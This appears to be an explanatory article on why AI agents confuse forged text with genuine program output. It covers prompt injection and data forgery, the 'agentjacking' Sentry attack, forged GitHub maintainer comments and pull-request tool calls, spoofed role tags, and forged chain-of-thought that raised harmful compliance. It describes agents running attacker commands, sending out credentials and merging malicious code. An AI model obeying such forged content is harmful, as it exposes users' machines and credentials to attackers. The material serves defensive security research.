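# Why AI agents cannot reliably tell genuine program output from forged content, and what provenance and authentication can do about it

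## How an agent reads program output, and what a forgery is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so the model can call tools and act on what they return. People use agents to answer email, sort support tickets, browse the web and repair software. In most of this work, the agent starts by reading text, such as a log, a ticket or an error report, and uses it to decide what to do next.

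Outsiders can write into many of those records. Anyone with an account can comment on a public bug report, and anyone can send an email. An outsider can therefore write text that looks like program output or a message from someone the user trusts. Deployed agents have mistaken fake error reports in Sentry, a service that collects crash reports, for genuine ones. Engineers have proposed training models to recognise sources, signing genuine messages, sending commands through a separate channel, having ordinary code track where data came from, and limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. They disagree about what a proof of origin proves and how much each defence reduces the useful work an agent can do.

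### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer's software crashes, and the developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a maintainer (someone in charge of the project) recommends in a public discussion of the bug. The program around the model sends it the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and a description of the available tools, followed by the developer's request. The model cannot open the discussion itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the program runs the tool. Here the tool fetches the discussion from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the text it returns is called the tool result. The program adds this result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model then either requests another tool call, perhaps to run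 the recommended command, or gives its final answer.

On each pass, the program sends the model the original messages, the model's own earlier replies and the new tool result. This growing text, called the context, is all the model has to go by, since it keeps no separate log of the tools it has called. If the context contains a tool call followed by a result, then as far as the model can tell, that call took place.

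Tools mostly return plain text. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language model applications to outside data and tools (Model Context Protocol, *Specification*, 2025). In an example from the version published in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an agent calls a weather tool for New York and receives one block of type "text", with the temperature and cloud cover on separate lines. A stranger's comment in a bug report can reach the model in the same form. MCP cannot enforce its own security principles, so it leaves that to the people who build on it.

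### One sequence, divided by marks

The model reads its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Instructions, conversation and tool results follow one another in that sequence, and role tags mark whose text comes next.

OpenAI (2025) documented the message format for its gpt-oss models. Every message opens with a special marker and a short header that includes a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. A second marker opens the content and a third closes it. When a weather tool returns a result, the header includes the tool's name, the content is a line of JSON (a common text format for structured data) giving 20 degrees and sun, and the next message follows immediately. The roles also set the order of precedence when instructions conflict, with system at the top and tool at the bottom. OpenAI trains its models to ignore malicious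 instructions in tool output.

Anthropic's interface, by contrast, has no tool role. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the program returns results inside a message with the role "user", in a block marked as a tool result. The same guide encourages developers to write error messages that include what the model should try next, such as waiting 60 seconds before a retry. Genuine program output can therefore contain directions too, and a model that dismissed every direction in a tool result as hostile would be worse at its job.

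Role tags are also coarse. A tag marks a whole tool result as coming from a tool, and models do not reliably respect even that. It does not show who wrote each part of the result. Finer distinctions depend on delimiters, the quotation marks, braces or tags that separate one part of structured text from the next. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of separation: between one tool call with its result and the next, between objects within a result, such as emails, and between the fields of an object. An outsider can try a forgery at any level, including a complete tool call that never happened and a matching result.

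### Who writes which field

Here is a comment from the bug discussion, cut down to three fields:

```json
{
  "author": "passerby42",
  "role": "none",
  "body": "Same crash here on version 2.3."
}
```

The commenter wrote only the last value. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments*, the body is the only content a commenter must supply. GitHub adds the account name, the account's relation to the project (here shortened to "role"), an ID number and the times of posting and editing in its reply.

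| Part of the record | Who writes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Field names | GitHub | trusted |
| Value of "author" | GitHub, from the account that posted | trusted |
| Value of "role" | GitHub, from its record of the project | trusted |
| Value of "body" | the commenter | untrusted |

The last column follows Choi and colleagues, who treat whatever the tool or agent generates by its own logic as trusted, and whatever an attacker can control, directly or indirectly, as untrusted. By this definition even a real maintainer's advice is untrusted data, because it sits in a body field that anyone could have filled. The advice is usable because the author and role beside it are trusted, and the developer's request depends on that pairing.

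Now suppose the commenter writes a longer body. In outline:

```
author:  passerby42
role:    none
body:    Same crash here on version 2.3.
         (characters resembling the end of one comment
          and the start of another)
         (a maintainer's name, where an author would stand)
         (the role of maintainer)
         (a command that supposedly fixes the crash)
```

A parser, code that reads structured text by fixed rules, finds one comment by passerby42 with a long, odd body. A model may mistake part of that body for a second comment, written by a maintainer.

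Conventional software prevents this confusion by escaping. It puts a backslash before each quotation mark in outside text, so the parser treats the mark as part of the text rather than the end of it. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends wrapping outside text in JSON for this reason and calls the resulting delimiters "unambiguous", which they are for a parser.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the same holds for models. They built 157 cases from emails, calendar entries, GitHub comments, web pages and similar tool results, and asked simple questions such as who wrote the first comment. With no attack present, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 81 to 85 percent of the JSON questions correctly, so they could read the format. When an outside field contained a fake record with escaped quotation marks, the models returned the attacker's value in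 31 to 43 percent of attempts. GPT-5.2 accepted 39 percent of forgeries even when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks. Layout mattered more than the choice of marks. When the fake fields did not form a complete record, the attacks' success rate across the six models fell to between 12 and 20 percent.

All six models date from 2025, and later ones may read more carefully. But escaping gives them little help, because it is an instruction to a parser, which a model is not. Anthropic's advice is meant to keep outside text from passing as a command, not to keep a model from misreading who wrote a comment.

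### Instruction injection and data forgery

Prompt injection is any attack in which text that an outsider places in the context changes what the agent does. Choi and colleagues divide it into two kinds, using the following notation. The model is a function $LLM(I, (D_T, D_U))$ that takes instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$, and returns tool calls and a final answer. The attacker can write only into $D_U$, so an attack text $D_A$ turns $D_U$ into $D_U \| D_A$, meaning untrusted data with the attack embedded in it.

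In an instruction injection, the model treats the attack text as part of the instructions:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

The sign ≈ means that both sides produce almost the same output. Suppose a comment contains an instruction for the agent to drop its task and send the developer's passwords somewhere. The comment succeeds in this sense if the agent acts as though the developer had given that instruction.

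In a data forgery, which Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the model treats the attack text as trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

The left-hand side is unchanged because in both attacks the outsider writes into a field that outsiders may write into. The attacks differ in what the model's output then resembles. Because the definitions compare outputs, a tester can apply them without a theory of what goes on inside the model, by checking whether the agent behaves as it would if GitHub itself had put the maintainer's name on the comment.

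A data forgery does not change $I$, which makes it hard to detect. The developer asked for the maintainer's fix, and the agent is trying to apply it, but is wrong about who recommended the command. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request finds no mismatch. Ranking the user above tools does not help either, because the agent is already obeying the user.

Choi and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5.2, with no added defences, through simulated office tasks such as email and banking. Of 935 instruction injections, 0.2 percent succeeded, compared with 49.1 percent of 108 data forgeries. The instruction injections came ready-made with the benchmark, so an attacker who wrote fresh ones would presumably succeed more often, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

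A plain lie is different from a forgery. If passerby42 posts a harmful command under that name and claims that it works, the author field is correct, so nobody has forged anything, and the model may read the record perfectly. An agent that runs the command has made the mistake of trusting a stranger.

### The lesson of SQL injection

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The security company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. A Twitter user coined the phrase the same month, and Willison (2022) popularized it in September by proposing it as the name in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence submitted for translation could make the model print something else instead of translating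 it. In those examples the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead plant text where a model was likely to retrieve it, on a web page or in an email. They demonstrated these indirect injections against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion tools.

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack that dates from the 1990s. Websites used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language used to query databases. A visitor who typed a quotation mark in the right place could end the input early, and the database would run whatever followed as a command. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. Willison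 hoped for a model interface that worked the same way, but in April 2023 he added that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing architecture.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database treats commands and data differently by design, while a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C would rather compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises putting the effort into ordinary code that constrains what the system can do.

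The analogy also breaks down in how precise an attacker must be. An attacker on a database must use the exact character that the parser looks for, so a defender knows which characters to neutralise. A model can accept substitutes, as GPT-5.2 did with dollar signs. Even a perfect equivalent of the parameterised query, which kept all instructions separate from data, would not stop the forged comment, because the real maintainer's name and the fake one are both data.

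### Provenance and authentication

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. In the bug discussion, the author and role fields are the provenance of the body beside them. Authentication means checking that a message comes from the party it names and that nobody has altered it. GitHub authenticates commenters when they log in, and the agent's tool can authenticate GitHub when it connects. The forgery can still work when both checks succeed, because the model misreads the text afterwards.

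A digital signature is one way to authenticate a message. The sender uses a private key to compute a value from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key produced the value and that the message has not changed. A message authentication code (MAC) works similarly, but the sender and verifier share one secret key. Either of them could have produced the MAC, so it cannot prove to a third party which of them did. In both cases, ordinary code has to do the check, which covers whatever the sender included. If GitHub signed the whole record above, the signature would verify even though the record includes the fake maintainer.

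A source label is a tag that a program attaches to data to record its origin or how far to trust it. For example, code could label the body of every comment as outside text before the model reads it, and keep the label on any command the agent copies from that body. The label needs no cryptography, but it is reliable only if the code attaches it correctly and keeps it attached. If the code does this, it can block any labeled command, regardless of which author the model attributes the command to.

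## Fake reports and comments that deployed agents believed

Researchers have used forged records to take over commercial agents used at work. The best-known case involves the crash-reporting service Sentry. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes how a stranger could send Sentry an invented error report and get a developer's coding agent to run a command from it. The researchers, Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran (The Hacker News, 2026), called the technique "agentjacking".

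Nearly all the figures on the Sentry attack come from Tenet, which sells software for securing agents and so had a commercial reason to make the problem look serious. It launched on 17 June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), eight days after the post appeared, and a Tenet Security sales sheet advertises its product as a defence against "agentjacking".

### How a stranger's report reaches the agent

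A website that uses Sentry sends every visitor's browser a Data Source Name (DSN), a web address that contains a key and a project number. When the page crashes, the browser uses the DSN to report the error to the right project. Any visitor can read the page's code, so the key cannot be secret. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says that publishing the DSN is safe because the key lets people submit events but not read them. It acknowledges that anyone can use a DSN to send "any information they want", but calls such abuse rare. It suggests blocking the sender's IP address or replacing the key, but a public website sends the new key to every visitor too. Sentry's help centre also tells customers that a visible DSN is not a security vulnerability.

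That was a reasonable judgement while only people read the reports. A false report might waste a few hours of a developer's time, but it could not do anything by itself. An agent connected to Sentry reads the same reports and can also run commands on the developer's computer.

The attacker copies the DSN from the website and uses it to submit an event, which Sentry accepts as an ordinary application error. The sender controls almost everything in the event, including the message, the tags and the stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the crash), according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*. Tenet's researchers put Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and code blocks, in the message and in the names of the context fields, where an application records extra details about a crash. In a Sentry event, unlike a GitHub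 comment, a stranger can therefore write some of the field names as well as the values.

Later, the developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, the program that gives agents access to Sentry's data. The forged report has a "Resolution" section that is formatted like Sentry's own template and recommends a diagnostic command. That command downloads a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and runs it with all the developer's permissions. Firewalls and malware detectors have little evidence of an attack, because the developer authorised the agent both to read error reports and to run commands.

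Hackread's *Agentjacking* classes this as instruction injection, and the fake section does tell the agent to run a command. By Choi and colleagues' definitions, it is at least as much a data forgery, because the agent behaves as though Sentry had recommended the command.

### What Tenet measured

The package in Tenet's test was harmless. HEAL Security reports that the package checked environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, often including passwords), measured the size of configuration files for the cloud service AWS and the software tool Docker, and inspected network interfaces. It then sent a summary to Tenet's server under a header that labelled it a responsible-disclosure security scan. It is unclear whether the organisations had agreed to the test. The software company Pinggy calls them "consenting", but the header looks like an explanation for people who had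 not been warned.

By inspecting website code and searching public indexes, Tenet found at least 2,388 organisations with DSNs that an attacker could use. These organisations would accept a forged report, but the search does not show how many would have acted on one. An agent could do so only if someone at the organisation had connected it to Sentry and let it run commands.

More than 100 agents ran the package, and their users ranged from individual developers to a company worth about $250 billion. This is the most informative of Tenet's findings, because each agent had real access to someone's machine and the package could report back only if an agent had run it.

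The third figure is a success rate of 85 percent, and press accounts differ on what it covers. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) applies it to Anthropic's Claude Code alone, while *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Calculating a success rate also requires counting the agents that read the report and did nothing. A package that reports only when it runs can't count those agents, so the rate presumably comes from runs that Tenet could watch from start to finish. It is good evidence that the attack usually worked under Tenet's conditions, but a poor estimate of how often it would work at any given company. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions notes that nobody has independently reproduced the figures.

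### Why warnings did not help

Tenet also tried telling the agents to ignore untrusted data, in system prompts and in skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. Agents ran the command anyway. "You cannot fix this with a better prompt", Tenet wrote, in a passage that Callahan quotes. The passage gives no rate, so it shows that detailed warnings can fail but not that they never help.

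Sternberg's explanation, given in an interview with TechSpective (2026), is that an agent that comes across a plausible problem reasons its way to a fix and then treats the fix as the result of its own investigation. The agent does not apply the warning about outside data because it does not see the fix as outside data.

This is an interpretation of how the agents behaved, and there may be a simpler reason. The developer has asked the agent to fix the errors, and most of what it knows about them comes from Sentry. If it distrusted all of that, it could hardly start. To obey the warning and still do the job, it would have to use the stack trace but reject the recommended command, although the same stranger wrote both. *Agentjacking* (2026), a commentary on Tenet's research, similarly argues that an agent forbidden to trust what Sentry returns is no use for fixing Sentry errors.

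A narrower rule, such as never installing a package that an error report recommends, would be easier to follow but would block some genuine repairs. Sternberg argues that telling a legitimate installation from a malicious one takes knowledge of the particular business, which the companies that train the models do not have.

### Sentry's response

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Tenet says Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to change the design, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry switched on a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test. HEAL Security reports that Sentry also suggested fixing the problem in model-side middleware, which is software that inspects text on its way to the model. *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry had issued no statement of its own as of mid-June, so this account of its reasons comes from Tenet.

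The reasons are fairly good. Sentry has to accept reports from strangers' browsers because much of its customers' software crashes there. Genuine reports often contain commands and code, so no simple filter can pick out the malicious ones. If a filter blocks a single string, an attacker can get around it by changing the wording. Still, Sentry knows which parts of a report the sender wrote and which come from its own templates. Its MCP server could pass that distinction on to the agent's software, even if Sentry cannot tell honest senders from dishonest ones.

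Sternberg told TechSpective that he accepts Sentry's technical point but does not think it settles who is responsible. Sentry cannot see what a customer's agent does with a report, and Anthropic cannot see enough of a customer's business to judge every command. Cloud computing companies and their customers took years to agree on who had to secure what, and nobody has yet divided that responsibility for agents.

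### Firewall logs, alerts and a second agent

At the DEF CON security conference in August, Tenet presented similar attacks on three services under the name "ghostjacking". SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes them.

Cloudflare routes and filters web traffic for other companies. When its firewall blocks a suspicious request, it can log the request word for word, which lets an outsider put text in the log. Tenet's researchers sent requests containing instructions, and the firewall blocked and logged all of them. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions, pointed the company's domain at an address the attacker controlled and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

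Datadog, a monitoring service, uses public keys much like Sentry's, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them on the internet. An attacker with one of these keys can plant a fake alert that calls for an urgent diagnostic. Claude Code ran the command in such an alert and sent out cloud credentials.

The new attack on Sentry used two agents. Seer, Sentry's own agent for analysing errors and proposing fixes, read a forged report and adopted the fake fix as its own proposal. A coding agent that trusted Seer then carried it out. The coding agent was right that the proposal came from Seer, but Seer had based it on a stranger's text.

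Tenet says it also had an AI agent devise an attack, in a laboratory test with separate sessions for attacker and target. The attacking agent learned something from each refusal about the wording the target would accept, and revised the text until the target complied. A product that resists a fixed set of forgeries may therefore still fail against an attacker who can practise on a copy of it.

### A false button, a false maintainer and a false review

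Choi and colleagues, a mainly university-based team, demonstrated data forgery on six products in three situations, each of which involves an agent depending on a different piece of trusted data. They have published their test material for others to run.

The first target was the browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on them for the user. Instead of giving the model a page's raw code, the agent's software gives it a summary that numbers each button, link and piece of text. The software also keeps a private map from each number to the real element on the page. If the model outputs a command to click element 7, the software looks up 7 in the map and clicks whatever element it finds there.

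Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a product's reviews, and the shop's "Buy Now" button is element 3. The attacker posts a review containing a line that looks like the page summary's entry for a "Read More" button, also numbered 3. The model takes this for a real button and asks to click element 3 to see the rest of the reviews. The software looks up element 3 in its map, which the attacker has not changed, and clicks "Buy Now", buying the product. The attacker can predict the number because the software numbers elements in the order they appear.

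The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and a browser extension called Nanobrowser. Antigravity, a coding agent that can browse the web, also lists each element's screen position, and the researchers forged these coordinates to make the agent click a spot they chose. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas because Atlas identifies elements by random values generated at run time, which an attacker cannot predict.

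The second demonstration tested the forged maintainer's comment on three coding agents as users run them: Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents checked the author and generally declined to run the harmful command when it came openly from an ordinary account. When the forgery made it appear to come from a maintainer, all three ran it.

The attack worked whether the agents fetched the discussion with GitHub's command-line tool or through its MCP server, and whether the discussion came as plain text or JSON. For the plain-text version, the researchers imitated the bold type and line breaks that set off authors' names.

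In the third demonstration, the researchers forged one of the agent's own actions. A developer asks the agent to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and to merge it if it is safe. The agent normally fetches the contributor's description of the change first and then the code. The attacker writes a description that imitates the second step, with a request for the code followed by a result showing a harmless change. The agent treats this as code it has already fetched, finds nothing wrong with it and merges the pull request. It never opens the real change, which is malicious and reaches everyone who installs the software afterwards.

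Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all merged the change. Claude Code separates tool calls from their results with tags, Codex with line breaks and Gemini CLI with special markers. The researchers got the models to reveal these separators, then imitated all three. Extracting the separators took some skill, but an attacker needs to do it only once for each product.

Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers before submitting the paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Acknowledging a report doesn't mean the flaw was fixed, and current versions may behave better or worse than those tested.

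### What the user saw before approving

Claude in Chrome asks for confirmation before it clicks, and the three coding agents ask by default before they run a command. The attacks still succeeded because the approval requests left out the one fact that would have exposed the forgery.

| Action | What the user saw | What would have exposed the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a page | that the agent wanted to click an element | which element it was |
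| Run a command | the command, with reasoning that a maintainer had recommended it | which account had posted it |
| Merge a pull request | the merge, with reasoning that the code was safe | whether the agent had fetched the code |

With the coding agents, the model that misread the record also wrote the explanation. The explanation was coherent and reflected the model's actual, mistaken reading, and it made approval easier. A developer could have caught the forgery by checking GitHub, but Choi and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of having an agent review the code.

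In all three cases the agent's software had the missing fact or could have recorded it. The map linked element 3 to "Buy Now", the data from GitHub listed the true author, and the program that runs the tools could have kept a list of the tools it ran. A confirmation message built from these records would have given the user something to check. The failures are therefore evidence against approval prompts that rely on the model's own account, but weaker evidence against human approval in general.

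Along with its research, Tenet released agent-jackstop, a free set of configurations for Claude Code and Cursor. According to Callahan, these treat whatever arrives through MCP as untrusted and require a person's approval before the agent runs a command that came from an outside tool. Given Tenet's own finding about warnings, most of the protection has to come from the approval. Approval will help if the developer can see that the command came from a public error report. A developer who sees only a plausible diagnostic step, after many similar requests that day, will probably approve it.

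### Attacks outside the laboratory

Public evidence that criminals use these forgeries is thin. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reported in June that it was unclear whether anyone had exploited the Sentry technique outside Tenet's tests. In April, the magazine that published Muncaster's report ran a headline about researchers finding ten prompt injection payloads "in the wild". Finding such a payload proves that somebody tried an attack, but not that any agent obeyed it.

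Demonstrations cannot fill this gap, because they measure something else. The number of agents that a given forgery takes over in a year is roughly

$$N \times r \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of forged records that attackers plant, $r$ is the average number of times a capable agent reads each one, and $s$ is the share of those readings that end with the agent doing what the attacker wants. Tenet's 85 percent is an estimate of $s$, for wording that Tenet had chosen and the agents of June 2026. Its count of 2,388 organisations has some bearing on how large $N$ could become, since one forged report can go to thousands of projects at almost no cost. Neither figure reveals how many attackers are trying. The demonstrations by Choi and colleagues prove that $s$ was above zero for each product they broke, which is enough to show that the product needs repair.

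The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak reassurance, because a successful one would be hard to notice. Tenet's package identified itself in a header, which a real attacker would leave out. In the company's records, the attack would look much like an ordinary repair, in which a developer asks an agent to fix an error and the agent reads a Sentry report and installs a package. An investigator who later found stolen credentials in use would have to trace the theft to that session and to a single error report, then work out that no crash had produced the report.

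## Why a model takes an imitation for the real thing

The fake Sentry report and the fake maintainer's comment worked for different reasons. Anyone who has a website's DSN can send Sentry an event identical to a genuine one, so an agent that reads only the event can't tell them apart, however carefully it reads. The fake comment sat inside the body field of another comment, where a parser would have found it. The models had that evidence but misread it, and a model that read more carefully would catch the fake.

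### Identical text

Suppose a server writes this line to its log whenever a backup fails:

```
02:14:07 ERROR backup failed: disk full
```

An outsider who can write to the log can write the same line as the program. A person, program or model that sees only the line has to treat both versions alike, because they are identical. If an agent acts on the genuine line with probability $a$, it also acts on the forged one with probability $a$. It therefore wrongly ignores genuine lines at a rate of $1-a$ and wrongly acts on forgeries at a rate of $a$, so the two error rates add up to one. Making the agent more suspicious means it acts on fewer forgeries but ignores more genuine lines.

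Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result for a whole stream of text:

$$\frac{P(\text{forged}\mid x)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{forged})}{P(x\mid \text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{forged})}{P(\text{genuine})}$$

Here $x$ is the text, and the first ratio on the right compares how often a forger would produce it with how often the real program would. A careless forger writes things the program rarely writes, which makes the ratio large and exposes the forgery. If the forger imitates the program's usual output closely, the ratio is one, and reading the text doesn't change the agent's belief about whether it is genuine. The agent then needs evidence from outside the text, such as how the line arrived or a second record that the forger cannot write to.

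When a message states its own origin, that statement is just more text. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), which studied labels describing where an agent's messages come from, compares them to email headers, which anyone can fake. Even though the system prompt in its tests declared all incoming content untrusted, the share of attacks that Claude failed to refuse rose from 13 to 52 percent with a realistic forged label.

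An agent can be much harder to fool when it has a second record to check. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested whether false warnings could make agents abandon legitimate tasks when the agents could look up whether a task had approval. With truthful labels on the warnings, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave up 0, 27 and 0 percent of tasks. Forged labels made little difference, with rates of 0, 20 and 7 percent. In the runs the researchers inspected, agents compared the warning with the approval record. When the attacker altered that record, the agents gave up 93 to 100 percent of tasks, which was correct because the tasks no longer had approval.

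*Compaction Laundering* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents that summarize their own context when it grows too long. The researchers planted a fake tool result showing that a downloaded script had the right checksum, a short value computed from a file to confirm that nobody has changed it. Summaries flagged this result as unreliable because it conflicted with the agent's own inspection of the script, although in one run the agent still executed the script. The researchers also planted a fake message in which the user approved the script. The summaries kept this approval because it was labeled as the user's and nothing else in the context could confirm or refute it. Many program outputs are equally hard to check. For example, an agent that reads a report of a crash on a stranger's phone usually has no other evidence of the crash to compare it with.

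### A simple rule that models do not follow

Role tags should be much easier to check, because an outsider cannot copy them exactly. Each message opens and closes with special tokens that only the software around the model can insert. If a web page contains the same characters, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives something different. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could identify any passage's source by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name after it. A two-layer network could apply this rule, and commercial models have dozens of layers.

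Models don't reliably ignore imitation role tags. In *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026), putting these tags inside tool results raised the average success rate of attacks from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo, a test environment of simulated office tasks. Edelman and colleagues tried newer models and combined the tags with text phrased like a user's request. They also needed to know how often a model would carry out the same malicious task for a real user, since some models refuse some tasks no matter who asks.

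| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the forged user message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |

For the first three models, a message forged inside a tool result was about as effective as a real one from the user. In a simpler test, Edelman and colleagues drew the attacker's task from the same pool of harmless chores as the user's, so that the model had no reason to refuse it. The forgery succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters unescaped, so agents in products that filter tool results may do better.

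### What the role probes measured

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models work out who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. They call the resulting mistake role confusion. To test this, they needed to know which role a model internally assigns to text before it replies.

A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the token from a weighted sum of those numbers. To train a probe that predicts a token's role, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of general web text and wrapched each one in five different role tags (system, user, tool, the model's reply and the model's private reasoning). Because the five copies had the same words, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on the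 activations. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data, because text with a user tag nearly always sounds like a user too, and the probe could have learned either cue.

For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role, for example

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

CoTness is the matching score for private reasoning, known as chain of thought. Ye and colleagues first measured it on a tomato-growing conversation with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, and looked at the passages the model had written as private reasoning.

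| Tags around the reasoning | Average CoTness |
|---|---|
| Correct reasoning tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags | 85% |

In the second row, the probe gave almost the same score without the tag, even though it had learned to detect the tag's effect. Something in the style of the reasoning, such as its clipped sentences, must affect the activations in the same way as the tag. In the third row, where the tag and the style conflict, the tag made no visible difference, and userness was only 2 percent.

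Agents face this conflict when a tool result contains text that sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and ran them through four open models. The messages averaged 84 to 99.7 percent Userness in user tags, depending on the model, and still averaged 76 to 88 percent in tool tags, where the score for the tool role never passed 20 percent.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether these scores were related to behaviour. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They placed the same command in 212 different contexts, some of which stated that the user had written it, while others imitated the message headers of other models. They made 1,000 attempts and measured Userness on the words of the command alone. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of the attempts with the lowest Userness and 70 percent of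 those with the highest. Statements that the text came from the user were especially effective at raising the score, making up 24 percent of the contexts but all of the top 5 percent by Userness.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues changed the style of forged reasoning but kept its argument. In this attack, the attacker adds a paragraph to a harmful request that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. Without the forged paragraph, six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with 0 to 4 percent of the harmful requests. With it, the GPT-5 models complied with 17 to 52 percent and the other three with more than 80 percent. When another model rewrote each forged paragraph in ordinary prose without changing its content, the attack's average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing just the phrase "The user" lowered the success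 rate from 61 to 42 percent. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still don't use the tags to identify its source. If so, other imitations would still work, and Edelman and colleagues' results on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 suggest that they do.

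### Whether the confusion causes the obedience

A probe score that predicts success could still be a side effect of whatever makes the model obey. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), worried that the probe might be like a thermometer, which can show who is ill even though cooling it doesn't cure them. Mogford examined this in *Role confusion* (2026), a replication of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong. On gpt-oss-20b, the main results had the same direction as the paper's but differed in size.

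To test whether what the probe measures causes the attack to succeed, Mogford changed the activations directly while leaving the text alone. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction changed the CoTness score but barely changed how often the attack worked. Pushing them along a direction built specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to answer the question. A stronger method replaced the activations of the forged passage with those of its plainly worded version. Success fell from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Mogford also found that among forgeries with the same style, the probe no longer predicted which would succeed. Mogford acknowledges that these experiments, which used 16 harmful questions and one model, don't settle the question.

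A co-author replied that the claimed cause is role confusion itself, which the probe only measures. In the web page experiment, the command stays the same and only its surroundings change. Any hidden factor that explained the results would have to respond both to real tags and to false claims about the source, and also make the model more obedient. The co-author argued that such a factor would be the perceived role, or part of it.

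The reply assumes that the surroundings affect obedience only through the perceived role. A model could instead correctly identify a passage as tool output and still accept the statement in it that the user sent the command, much as someone can know that a letter came through the post and be wrong about who wrote it. Ye and colleagues found that Userness predicted success even among surroundings that all named the user as the source, which makes this alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out. Under either explanation, the rewriting experiment still shows that wording a human reader would consider irrelevant changed whether the models complied.

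### How a model comes to rely on the wrong cue

Style is only part of the explanation. Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading cues, then asked them directly who had sent a given passage. Some conversations had misleading content but no fake structure, while others had fake structure around random text that belonged to no role. Both kinds often fooled every model, though models differed in which cue they relied on more.

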